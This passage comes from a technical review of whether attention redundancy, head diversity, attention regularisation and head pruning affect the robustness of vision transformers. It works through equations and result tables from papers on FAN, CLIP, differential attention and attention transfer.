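They also tested the idea directly by adding a term to adversarial training that pushes every head in the last layer to spread its attention evenly. On four datasets, this raised detection scores under attack by 8 to 11 points, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and lowered scores without an attack by 1 to 3 points. Making the term five times as strong removed most of the benefit and made the model worse on ordinary images. The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation across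 scans, but it used adversarially trained anomaly detectors and doesn't show that spreading attention would protect an ordinary classifier.

### Stable attention maps are not the same as correct answers

A related result concerns attributions, which are maps of the parts of an image that supposedly explain a model's prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, study how far a small alteration of the image can change such a map. When the attribution comes from attention weights, they define the sensitivity of the original map $A$ as the largest possible distance to a map $A'$ after an attack, provided its entropy stays above a minimum:

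$$R(A) = \max_{A'}\,\lVert A'-A\rVert_2 \qquad\text{where}\quad H(A') > H_{\min}$$

They prove that the sensitivity falls as the minimum entropy rises. With four patches, for example, the maximum entropy is 2 bits. If the entropy must stay close to 2 bits, every permitted row of attention weights is close to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and an attacker can hardly change it. If the entropy can fall to zero, attention can move entirely from one patch to another, a distance of about 1.41.

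Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ViT-Base models from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and found that those with less evenly spread attention also had less stable attributions. They produced these differences by varying the learning rate, which may have changed other things that affect stability. In a separate test, they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights needn't sum to one. The relationship with the learning rate then changed, which supports their view that normalisation is part of the cause.

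The result is about the stability of attributions, not adversarial robustness. In the experiments, the search for the worst alteration favours those that change the attribution but barely change the model's predictions. A model could therefore have unstable attributions and still classify every attacked image correctly. Even perfectly stable attention would not guarantee correct classification, because an attack can change the values that the attention combines.

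The theorem also covers every map above the minimum entropy, whether or not an attacker could produce it. A head that attends by position to one fixed patch has zero entropy, which the theorem treats as the most sensitive case. But if its attention doesn't depend on the image, changing the image can't change where the head attends.

It is unclear whether FARE contradicts the idea that spreading attention helps. Its most helpful first-layer heads are "fixated" on white regions, while its harmful ones have more diffuse attention, so the findings seem to conflict. But PatchGuard concerns the last layer, and a head fixated on white regions can still spread its attention over many patches. If it attends evenly to 60 white background patches, its entropy is 5.9 bits, which is fairly high for an image with about 200 patches. Nie and colleagues don't report the entropy of these heads.

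### Are the heads of robust models less alike?

Croce and Hein come closest to comparing redundancy directly. They displayed the last-layer attention of the CLS token, which the model uses to classify the image, in two versions of DeiT-S, one trained normally and one adversarially. In the normal version, the six heads' attention maps were "mostly sparse and similar to each other". In the robust version, different heads attended to different parts of the object or to different objects. However, they showed only a few images and didn't measure how similar the maps were.

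They saw something similar in XCiT, a transformer with a different form of attention. The ordinary version had unusually strong activations at some patches in seemingly random positions, and the robust version did not. If several heads in an ordinary model attend to the same outlier patches, their attention maps will look alike even if the heads take different information from the rest of the image. Adversarial training might therefore make heads look less redundant by removing these outliers, without changing how many heads the model needs.

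*The Principle of Diversity* (2022) measures the similarity of attention maps in several vision transformers. It finds more diverse heads in a ViT trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly in the worst direction. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the method as a counterpart of adversarial training that alters the weights instead of the image. The result fits Croce and Hein's observation, but it concerns resistance to altered weights, which differs from resistance to altered images.

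PatchGuard, by contrast, adds a training term that pushes all the heads of the last layer towards even attention. If all the heads attended perfectly evenly, their maps would be identical. Greater robustness can apparently go with either more or less similar attention maps. Since heads with identical maps can still have different outputs, neither result settles whether robust models have more duplicate heads.

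Differences between layers complicate the question further. A robust model could have more sample-independent heads in its first layer than an ordinary one, and fewer duplicate heads in its last. Averaging the two into a single redundancy score would hide both differences.

A simple way to start a direct comparison would be to run the similarity and removal tests that Yun and Ro used on DeiT-Tiny on the normal and adversarially trained versions of DeiT-S. Jia and colleagues switched off CLIP's heads one at a time and found some whose removal changed accuracy on difficult images by more than 15%. They report no such test for TeCoA or FARE, but they compared the relevance maps of ordinary and robust CLIP and found the robust model's smoother and less concentrated. Those maps combine all the heads in a layer, so they don't show whether robust CLIP depends on more or fewer heads than ordinary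 CLIP.

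## Can regularising attention make a vision transformer more robust?

Several teams have trained vision transformers with a penalty on their attention and measured modest gains on corrupted or unfamiliar images. None has shown that the change in attention caused the gain. In the most careful test, lowering one kind of redundancy in the attention maps had no detectable effect on robustness. But the test changed attention only slightly, and in only one small model, so it doesn't refute the earlier results.

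### From a trait of robust models to a penalty

The reasoning behind these methods is simple. Researchers look for a trait that robust models have and ordinary ones lack, then train new models with a penalty for lacking it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda R$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $R$ measures how far the model is from having the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For instance, the first attention layer of the robust CLIP encoder FARE has nearly the same output for every image, so $R$ could measure how much that output varies between images.

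However, a trait of robust models may not be what makes them robust. Adversarial training changes every weight in a network, and some of the resulting differences may be by-products. For example, the last-layer heads of an adversarially trained DeiT might attend to different places because the model has learned better features and has more worth attending to. In that case, forcing an ordinary model's heads to attend to different places would reproduce the attention pattern without giving the model those features.

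A gain in robustness doesn't show that the trait caused it, because the penalty also acts on every weight. The penalty may discourage overfitting or change what the MLPs learn, so the trait may again be incidental. A convincing experiment would change the trait by several different amounts, show that little else changed, and check whether robustness changed too. It would also compare models of equal accuracy, since a more accurate classifier usually does better on unfamiliar images.

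### Making tokens attend to different places

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) examined the fully attentional network (FAN), a vision transformer that adds attention between channels to the usual attention between tokens. In its last layer, nearly all tokens attended to the same few patches, and adding noise to the image changed which patches those were. Guo and colleagues call this token overfocusing and suggest that it makes a model fragile. Yet FAN was one of the most robust designs available at the time, so a model can evidently overfocus and still be fairly robust.

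Their penalty lowers cross-row redundancy, the similarity between the rows of one attention map. Let $a_i$ be the row of token $i$ and $N$ the number of tokens. The method sets every weight below $\tau/N$ to zero, which gives $\hat a_i$, and compares each row with the average row $\bar a$:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat a_i\cdot\bar a}{\lVert\hat a_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar a\rVert}$$

The result is averaged over layers. It is 1 if all tokens attend to the same places. If each of 196 tokens attends to a different single token, it is $1/\sqrt{196}$, or about 0.07. Softmax gives every token some weight, and without the threshold, many tiny weights would add up and make unrelated rows look alike. With $\tau = 2$, weights below twice the average are ignored.

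Perfectly even attention has no weights above that threshold, so this penalty does not affect it. PatchGuard pushes the last layer towards even attention, which makes its rows identical. Although this seems to be the opposite of what Guo and colleagues' penalty encourages, both methods discourage many tokens from concentrating on the same few patches.

They trained FAN and RVT, another vision transformer designed for robustness, with and without the penalty. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, and ImageNet-P measures how often a model's prediction flips as an image changes slightly. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a standard classifier misclassifies, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions.

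| Test | FAN | FAN with penalty | RVT | RVT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 83.9 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | 46.1 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet-P flip rate (lower is better) | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 39.6 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy | 52.7 | 54.2 | 48.7 | 49.8 |

Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so the other gains don't come from a generally better classifier. The penalty also helped FAN label the pixels of street scenes, raising its score from 67.3 to 69.4 on corrupted scenes and from 60.6 to 63.1 on scenes at night or in fog, rain or snow.

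The improvement varied with the type of corruption. For FAN, the error fell by an average of 3.8 points on the three kinds of noise but only 0.8 points on the four kinds of blur, and it rose slightly for fog and changes in brightness. So the penalty doesn't protect against every kind of image damage.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Guo and colleagues compared penalty strengths and thresholds on ImageNet-C itself and kept the best. At thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, the error fell by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 at the chosen value of 2. They also report only one figure per model, without the spread between repeated training runs.

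The mechanism is uncertain too. With the penalty, attention on a noisy image stayed much closer to attention on the original, as intended. But the attention maps also became diagonal, meaning each token attended mostly to itself. A diagonal map is stable because it hardly depends on the image, and it moves little information between tokens. The model may have gained from this reduced exchange rather than from attention that drew on a wider range of patches.

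Guo and colleagues got their best results by combining the penalty with a module that mixes each token with its neighbours before attention. The combination lowered ImageNet-C error to 43.7 for FAN, by 1.9 points for DeiT-B and by 2.5 points for Swin-B. The method therefore isn't specific to FAN, though the DeiT-B and Swin-B tests don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the module. In the combined model, the average similarity between the maps of different heads was 0.27, down from 0.63 in the original. A method aimed at rows can therefore also make heads less alike, and a gain in robustness could come from the change in the rows or the change in the heads.

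### Making heads differ from one another

*The Principle of Diversity* penalises similarity between heads directly, along with similarity between patch representations and between weights. For attention, it treats each head's map as one long vector, makes these vectors the columns of a matrix $A$, and adds the following term to the loss:

$$R = \lVert A^{\top}A - I\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of $A^{\top}A$ is the dot product of two columns of $A$. If each map has length 1, the diagonal matches the identity matrix $I$, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between different heads.

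The attention penalty improved accuracy only slightly. On its own, it raised DeiT-Small's ImageNet accuracy from 79.78% to 80.03%. When added to the penalties on patch representations, it raised accuracy from 80.43% to 80.53%, and adding the penalty on weights brought it to 80.61%. A 24-layer version gained more from the full set of penalties, going from 80.03% to 81.79%, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the attention penalty.

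None of these figures measures robustness. *The Principle of Diversity* justifies the penalty partly by a mathematical link between less similar maps and a lower cap on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and it calls the resulting representations robust. But its main experiments report only accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, so people who cite it as evidence that diverse heads make a model robust are relying on the paper's motivation for the penalty rather than on a robustness test.

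Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, did test unfamiliar images, and they defined diversity by what each head responds to. For head $i$, they calculate how the model's top score would change with each input token if the signal passed through that head alone. This gives a gradient for every token, which they scale to length 1 and call $g_{i,n}$ for token $n$. The penalty is:

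$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ne j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g_{i,n}\cdot g_{j,n}\bigr)^2$$

It is zero when, for every token, the heads respond to unrelated directions in the input. Comparing attention maps would be a less direct test of whether heads use different information, since heads with identical maps can still have different gradients.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues used two datasets built to mislead a classifier. MNIST-CIFAR places a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The correct label is the vehicle. In training, the digit matches the vehicle 90% of the time, but in the test the two are unrelated. A model that uses only the digit would be right 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test. In Waterbirds, similarly, about 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background.

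They also tried choosing a head after training. They measured each head's accuracy on labelled images from the new distribution, kept the best one and set the rest to zero. The table gives accuracy on the shifted version of Waterbirds.

| Training | All heads | Best single head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| With gradient penalty | 83.9% | 88.0% |

The penalty alone added 0.5 points, less than the reported spread of 0.8. Choosing a head raised the ordinary model's score by 2.3 points and that of the model trained with the penalty by 4.1. On MNIST-CIFAR, the ordinary model scored 56.9%. Either the penalty or the choice of head alone raised this to between 62% and 65%, and the two together raised it to 70.1%.

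These gains depend on having labelled images from the new distribution, which are needed to choose a head. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore describe the results with selection as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve. They used the same kind of data to set the strength of the penalty.

The penalty seems to sort reliable and misleading features into different heads, but it doesn't indicate which features are reliable. When digits and vehicles were unrelated, most heads in the penalised model predicted one or the other but not both, while heads in the ordinary model overlapped more. This separation makes it easier to keep the right head, but if all the heads stay on, the digit heads can still mislead the classifier. The datasets are also extreme because each has one known misleading feature, and most changes in real images are less clear-cut.

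### Dropping or subtracting attention

*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) applies dropout, an older way of regularising a network, directly after the attention step during Fast AT, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. Fast AT was very unstable in vision transformers, and the paper finds that dropout steadied it, much as leaving out random image patches did. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes Attention Random Dropping as a warm-up strategy in adversarial training to improve robustness.

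We can't infer much about redundancy from steadier training, and dropout might even increase redundancy, as it seemed to in BERT on one of Bian and colleagues' measures. If dropout helps a model resist attack, it probably isn't because the heads became more diverse.

Differential attention builds the removal of unwanted attention into the model instead of adding a penalty. Each unit computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other before mixing the values:

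$$\mathrm{output} = (A_1 - cA_2)V$$

The number $c$ starts at 0.8 by default and changes during training. If both maps give some weight to the same irrelevant tokens, the subtraction cancels much of that weight. This might also help against an attack.

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show why it can do the reverse. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the sizes of the two maps' gradients with respect to a change in the image, and $\theta$ the angle between those gradients. The sensitivity $g$ of the difference is given by:

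$$g^2 = g_1^2 + c^2g_2^2 - 2c\,g_1g_2\cos\theta$$

Suppose $g_1 = g_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$. A change that moves both maps in the same direction mostly cancels, leaving a sensitivity of 0.2. If the maps move in opposite directions, the sensitivity is 1.8. Random noise is not biased towards the second case, but an attacker can search for it. Takahashi and colleagues found that opposed gradients were common in trained models, and they argue that training encourages them because useful subtraction requires one map to be high where the other is low.

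In one-layer models, differential attention was easier to attack than ordinary attention. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rate of successful attacks depended strongly on the starting value of $c$. With a limit of 1/255, the rate was 41% when $c$ started at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. The equation can explain the rise, since a larger $c$ makes opposed gradients more harmful, but not the fall, which Takahashi and colleagues attribute to excessive subtraction.

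Deeper models behaved differently. As the number of layers increased, attacks with a limit of 1/255 succeeded less often, and deep differential models became more robust than ordinary ones. At 4/255, attacks on both kinds usually succeeded. Takahashi and colleagues explain the reversal by cancellation that builds up over $D$ layers. They compare two upper limits on how much a disturbance can grow:

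$$\bigl(\bar\alpha\,\bar L_{\mathrm{diff}}\bigr)^{D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(\bar L_{\mathrm{ordinary}}\bigr)^{D}$$

The $\bar L$ terms are the average sensitivity per layer, and $\bar\alpha$ is the share of a disturbance that survives cancellation. If these averages are the same at every depth, the limit that is larger after one layer is also larger after twelve. The reversal can happen only if cancellation or sensitivity changes as layers are added, so it is better to treat it as an experimental finding than as a prediction of the theory.

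A version of CLIP with differential attention was more vulnerable to attack than ordinary CLIP on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, but the two differed little on ImageNet. So removing attention that looks redundant on ordinary images can make a model more or less robust to attack, depending on the model's depth and the attack's strength.

### Better attention without training the attention weights

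Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, improved both attention maps and adversarial robustness without training any attention weights. They had noticed that in supervised vision transformers such as DeiT-III, the MLPs add rapid variation from one patch to the next, which breaks up the outlines of objects. In DINO, a model trained without labels, this variation declines through the early layers instead. Let $\mu^{(i)}$ be the average spatial frequency of the patch representations after block $i$, which is higher when neighbouring patches differ more sharply. The main penalty counts every increase from one block to the next:

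$$R = \sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,\;\mu^{(i)} - \mu^{(i-1)}\bigr)$$

Wróbel and colleagues average it over the three main directions of the final patch representations. A second penalty keeps the orientation of the patterns from changing, and a third keeps the predictions close to those of the original model. They fine-tune only the MLPs and the classifier, for about 1,300 steps of 64 images each, which is less than a tenth of one pass through ImageNet.

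In the best head of DeiT-III's last block, the share of attention inside the box around the object rose from 66% to 86%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points across the three models tested. Accuracy under attack rose by up to 23.7 points for DeiT-III and by up to 11.0 and 9.5 points for the other two. The attacks were weak, with perturbation limits between 0.1/255 and 1/255, whereas the tests of TeCoA and FARE used 4/255. These gains may not hold under stronger attacks.

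The attention maps changed because the MLPs were passing different tokens to the attention layers. Neater attention and greater robustness can therefore both result from a change elsewhere in the network. A researcher who compared only the attention maps before and after might have concluded that attention on the object made the model more robust. That attention could still have contributed, which one could test by running the new MLPs with the original model's attention maps.

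### A direct test of cross-row redundancy

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to separating cause from by-product. Attention transfer trains a new model to copy a teacher's attention maps while learning its own features. Earlier work had found that such a model is nearly as accurate as one fine-tuned from the teacher's weights, but less robust to distribution shift. Ponnock asked whether anything about the attention maps accounts for the difference in robustness.

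Ponnock trained small vision transformers (ViT-S) on ImageNet-100 in three ways, with three random seeds for each. One group started from random weights and learned only from the labels. A second started from the weights of a teacher pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches. The third, the attention-transfer group, started from random weights and had an extra loss that penalised the KL divergence between its attention maps and the teacher's, for every head in every layer.

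Ponnock measured robustness by dividing a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images by its accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. He then averaged this ratio over four sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet. The robustness column in the table gives the range over the three seeds when an automatic rule ended training.

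| Training | Cross-row redundancy | KL divergence from teacher's maps | Share of accuracy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, labels only | 0.584 | 2.15 | 41.7–42.0% |
| Teacher's weights, fine-tuned | 0.513 | 1.65 | 49.1–49.6% |
| Attention transfer | 0.468 | 0.017 | 43.7–47.8% |

The attention-transfer models copied the attention almost perfectly, so a failure to transfer it can't explain their lower robustness. Ranking the groups by redundancy also doesn't rank them by robustness, since the attention-transfer models had the least redundant rows but were less robust than the fine-tuned models.

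The attention-transfer models also had the most concentrated rows, with an average entropy of 3.61, compared with 4.14 after fine-tuning. Token overfocusing therefore combines two separate properties, since each token in a model can attend to very few places without all tokens attending to the same ones.

Much of the robustness gap depended on when training stopped. The stopping rule had ended the three attention-transfer runs after 145, 220 and 290 epochs, and they trailed the fine-tuned models by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively. When Ponnock reran all three for the full 300 epochs, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, but cross-row redundancy did not change. In the run Ponnock followed most closely, redundancy had settled by epoch 24, while robustness was still rising near the end.

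Whether robustness matures late depends partly on how it is defined. Some researchers instead measure how far a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images exceeds the trend for models with the same accuracy on ordinary images. By that definition, robustness fell with longer training, and two of the three original gaps changed sign. Ponnock's main test avoids most of this problem by comparing equally accurate models.

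That test added the penalty of Guo and colleagues to attention transfer at four strengths, with three seeds for each. Before training the models, Ponnock predicted in writing that less redundant attention would narrow the gap. Ponnock used saved checkpoints to match the models' accuracy in two ways. The first compared each penalised model with the unpenalised model of the same seed, at an accuracy chosen for that pair, and the second compared all the models at about 82.5% accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the average change in the share of accuracy that survives.

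| Penalty strength | Change in cross-row redundancy | Change in robustness, matched by pair | Change in robustness, all at 82.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.29 points | −0.57 points |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +0.75 points | +0.82 points |
| 1.0 | −0.0100 | +0.23 points | −0.37 points |
| 3.0 | −0.0247 | −0.03 points | −0.55 points |

The penalty made the attention maps less redundant, as intended. At its strongest, it lowered redundancy by 0.0247, a little over half of the 0.0445 gap between attention transfer and fine-tuning, and results were similar across the three seeds. The entropy of the attention rows changed little, by at most 0.015, and penalised models that trained for all 300 epochs were as accurate as unpenalised ones. Robustness stayed within 1 point of its starting value on average and showed no trend as the penalty grew stronger.

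This is better evidence about causes than any of the earlier results, because Ponnock changed the trait by known amounts, held accuracy equal and checked for side effects. But the averages are imprecise because they come from only three seeds, and their 95% intervals range from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points. For the strongest penalty with pairwise matching, the changes for the three seeds were +1.7, −1.6 and −0.1 points.

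Most of that noise comes from the unpenalised models, which differed from one another by up to 4.3 points at the same accuracy. Comparing the strongest penalty directly with the weakest leaves those models out. At 82.5% accuracy, subtracting the weakest penalty's result from the strongest's for each seed gives differences of +0.12, −0.15 and +0.10 points, although redundancy differs by 0.022. Ponnock puts the measurement noise for a single pair at 0.5 to 1 point, so agreement this close must be partly luck. Still, it makes a hidden effect of several points less likely than the wide intervals suggest.

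The test is narrow in other ways. The penalty only lowers redundancy, so the experiment can't show what raising it would do. This matters because the fine-tuned models were more redundant than the attention-transfer models, and applying the penalty to the attention-transfer models widened that difference. There was also little gap left to close after full-length training.

Ponnock studied the rows within each head, not the similarity between heads, and ran no adversarial attacks. The result therefore does not show whether duplicate heads affect robustness, or whether cross-row redundancy affects resistance to attack. The evidence on corruption comes from a handful of single-seed runs. The model with the strongest penalty kept 69.5% of its accuracy on corrupted images, and the unpenalised model that trained for 300 epochs kept 70.7%. Ponnock did not match these two models for accuracy.

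### How the null result and the earlier gains can both be true

The same penalty changed attention by very different amounts in the two experiments. Guo and colleagues let it reshape the maps freely, and many tokens ended up attending mainly to themselves. In Ponnock's experiment, the loss for copying the teacher limited how far the maps could change. Even with the strongest penalty, their cosine similarity to the teacher's maps was 0.99, compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned models. The penalty closed half of the gap in redundancy, but that only meant lowering the score from 0.468 to about 0.444 in maps that otherwise barely changed. An effect on robustness that appears only past a threshold, or that requires a different pattern of attention, would not have shown up in this experiment.

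The starting points also differ. In FAN, nearly every token attended to the same few patches, which is the fault the penalty was designed to correct. In the second experiment, the teacher's attention was already less redundant than that of a model trained from labels alone (0.467 compared with 0.584). The penalty may help only where redundancy is high. Applying it to models trained from random weights on labels would have been a natural test, but Ponnock applied it only to attention transfer.

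The two versions of the penalty also differ slightly. Ponnock applied it to each head separately and notes that the code released by Guo and colleagues first averages the maps of all heads. Suppose there are two tokens, and in one head each attends only to itself, while in another each attends only to the other. Within each head the two rows don't overlap, so the penalty without the threshold is 0.71, the lowest possible for two tokens. In the averaged map, both rows are (0.5, 0.5) and the penalty is 1. Only the averaged version would push these two heads to change, so the original method may have worked partly by altering how heads divide the image between them.

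Another possibility is that the penalty improves robustness through changes outside the attention maps. In FAN and RVT, the features developed alongside the penalised attention for 300 epochs, and the rest of the network could adapt to it. Attention transfer fixed the attention pattern early and almost completely. If the benefit comes from what the MLPs and value matrices learn when attention is free to reorganise, attention transfer would have blocked it. Wróbel and colleagues raised robustness by training only the MLPs and the classifier, which is consistent with this explanation.

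The two experiments test only partly overlapping kinds of robustness. The second experiment does not compare equally accurate models on ImageNet-C, so it does not test the gains found there. Both teams used ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Dividing FAN's accuracy on these sets by its ordinary accuracy roughly matches Ponnock's measure, and on that scale the penalty added about 2 points. An effect of that size falls within the second experiment's wide intervals, although the direct comparison of strong and weak penalties shows no sign of it.

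Chance and tuning may account for some of the remaining gains. Equally accurate models that differ only in their random seed can be several points apart in robustness, and the comparisons for FAN and RVT each rest on a single reported figure. Luck is unlikely to explain all the gains, because they appear in two designs and on four tests. But a method tuned on ImageNet-C will tend to look somewhat better there than it would elsewhere.

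The results of Nicolicioiu and colleagues don't conflict with the null result. They separated the features that different heads respond to, which row similarity doesn't measure, and their largest gains came after a head had been chosen using labelled examples.

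## Does removing heads help or harm robustness?

Removing heads can help or harm robustness, depending on what the heads respond to. In CLIP, discarding the information about places from certain heads made the model much better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds. Other pruned vision transformers lost more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, but most of that evidence comes from methods that remove other parts along with the heads. No published study appears to have pruned only the heads of a standard ViT classifier and reported its accuracy on clean, corrupted, unfamiliar and attacked images together.

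### Why either result is possible

Suppose a classifier has three heads, which respond to cats' ears, whiskers and sofas, and it outputs "cat" if any of them is active. In the test pictures, every cat shows its ears and whiskers and sits on a sofa, and no other animal activates any of the heads. Removing any one head would cause no errors on these pictures, so this test can't show whether the removal helps or harms robustness. On other pictures, removing the sofa head would stop the model from mistaking a dog on a sofa for a cat, while removing the whisker head would make it miss a cat outdoors with its ears hidden.

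Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, give conditions under which pruning does more harm on noisy data. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\delta$ the change that pruning makes to them, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ the losses on clean and noisy data. If $\theta$ minimises the clean loss, the extra cost of pruning on noisy data is approximately:

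$$\bigl[\mathcal{L}_n(\theta+\delta)-\mathcal{L}_n(\theta)\bigr]-\bigl[\mathcal{L}_c(\theta+\delta)-\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\bigr] \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}_n(\theta)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}(\mathbf{H}_n-\mathbf{H}_c)\,\delta$$

The matrices $\mathbf{H}_n$ and $\mathbf{H}_c$ describe how sharply each loss curves. Gabetni and colleagues derive the result from two assumptions. They assume that the noisy loss curves more sharply in every direction, which makes the second term positive, and that the first term isn't negative, meaning that pruning doesn't move the weights in a direction that lowers the noisy loss.

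The assumption about the first term rules out the sofa head, whose removal lowers the loss on pictures of dogs on sofas. The approximation also requires a small $\delta$, but deleting a whole head may change the model a lot. The result therefore describes when pruning is worse under noise, but doesn't show that it usually is.

### Removing CLIP's background heads

The best evidence that removing heads can help comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who split CLIP's image vector into contributions from individual heads. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ from token $i$ is:

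$$c_{l,h,i} = P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,a_i^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$'s state before layer $l$, and $a_i^{l,h}$ is the CLS token's attention weight on it. $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ projects the result into the shared image-text space. The image vector is the sum of all these terms, plus the contributions of the MLPs and the CLS token's starting value. Summing over $i$ gives everything a head adds directly to the image vector, which one can compare with the vector of any sentence.

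Like the earlier attention layers described above, the MLPs contribute little directly. Replacing all the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points in three versions of CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore focused on the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-Large.

They labelled these heads using 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Their method, TextSpan, finds the description whose match with a head's output varies most between images. It then removes that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search. One head's top descriptions all named places, such as the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads' top descriptions concerned colours, letters or the number of objects, though many heads had no clear theme.

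They checked the labels by keeping only the part of each head's output that its 60 descriptions could express and replacing all other contributions with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the original model. This suggests the descriptions capture most of what the classifier uses, but it doesn't prove that each head has the role its top few descriptions suggest.

Gandelsman and colleagues then used the labels to reduce CLIP's reliance on the background in Waterbirds. They read the descriptions to find the heads associated with geographical locations or types of place, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. The table gives accuracy in percent.

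| Model | Worst group, original | Worst group, best random removal | Worst group, place heads removed | All images, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 / 83.8 |
| ViT-Large | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 / 84.2 |
| ViT-Huge | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 / 84.1 |

In ViT-Large, the worst group gained 25.2 points from removing the labelled heads and 10 from the best of five random removals. Picking the best of five favours the random baseline, so the advantage of removing the labelled heads is probably larger than this gap.

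Worst-group accuracy covers only one of the four groups and understates the change in ViT-Huge. The gap in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds measures reliance on the background more directly. The next table shows this gap, calculated from the published group accuracies.

| Model | Gap for water birds, before / after | Gap for land birds, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 22.6 / −1.1 points | 50.5 / 36.8 points |
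| ViT-Large | 26.9 / 14.3 points | 47.1 / 22.0 points |
| ViT-Huge | 32.6 / 19.0 points | 25.4 / 10.1 points |

The gap shrank in every case, so all three models relied less on the background. They also lost some of its help when it matched the bird. Accuracy for water birds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-Huge and from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-Base.

The method requires a person to know which cue is misleading. It also removes only direct contributions, as the ablation of CLIP's early layers does, so deleting the place heads from the network could give a different result.

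Other experiments on spurious cues had similar results. Lu and colleagues obtained a similar gain on Waterbirds by removing heads that attended to the background, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by keeping one head chosen with labelled examples.

### Removing a cue without removing a head

A head may carry useful information along with a misleading cue, so removing all of it can be wasteful. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, remove individual features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and estimated how strongly each feature affects later ones. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the estimate is:

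$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u_0)$$

Here $m$ is the score of the class in question relative to the average class, and $u_0$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. The product estimates how much of the class score depends on $u$ through its effect on $d$. The method works backwards from the last layer, keeping the few features with the strongest links to those already selected.

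In ImageNet, pictures of freight cars often contain graffiti. For one such picture, the method traced the freight-car feature back to features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Kim and colleagues found similar misleading features in six other classes and switched them off. They then tested how well the model distinguished pictures of the real object from pictures containing only the misleading feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

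| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Telling the object from the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Misleading features switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, an earlier method | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The change achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement, even though SpuFix analyses all of a class's training images and Kim and colleagues examined only one per class. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so measuring only that would have missed both the model's reliance on graffiti and its improvement.

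The experiment supports the idea that removing misleading information helps, but it isn't evidence about heads. The method follows features through the residual stream and bypasses the attention modules, so it doesn't identify which heads, if any, write the graffiti feature.

### Heads that respond to irrelevant content

A head can respond to irrelevant parts of an image without making the model less robust. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) studied a 144-head ViT trained to locate chirps (sounds whose pitch rises or falls) in synthetic spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The spectrograms also showed titles, axis labels and colour bars.

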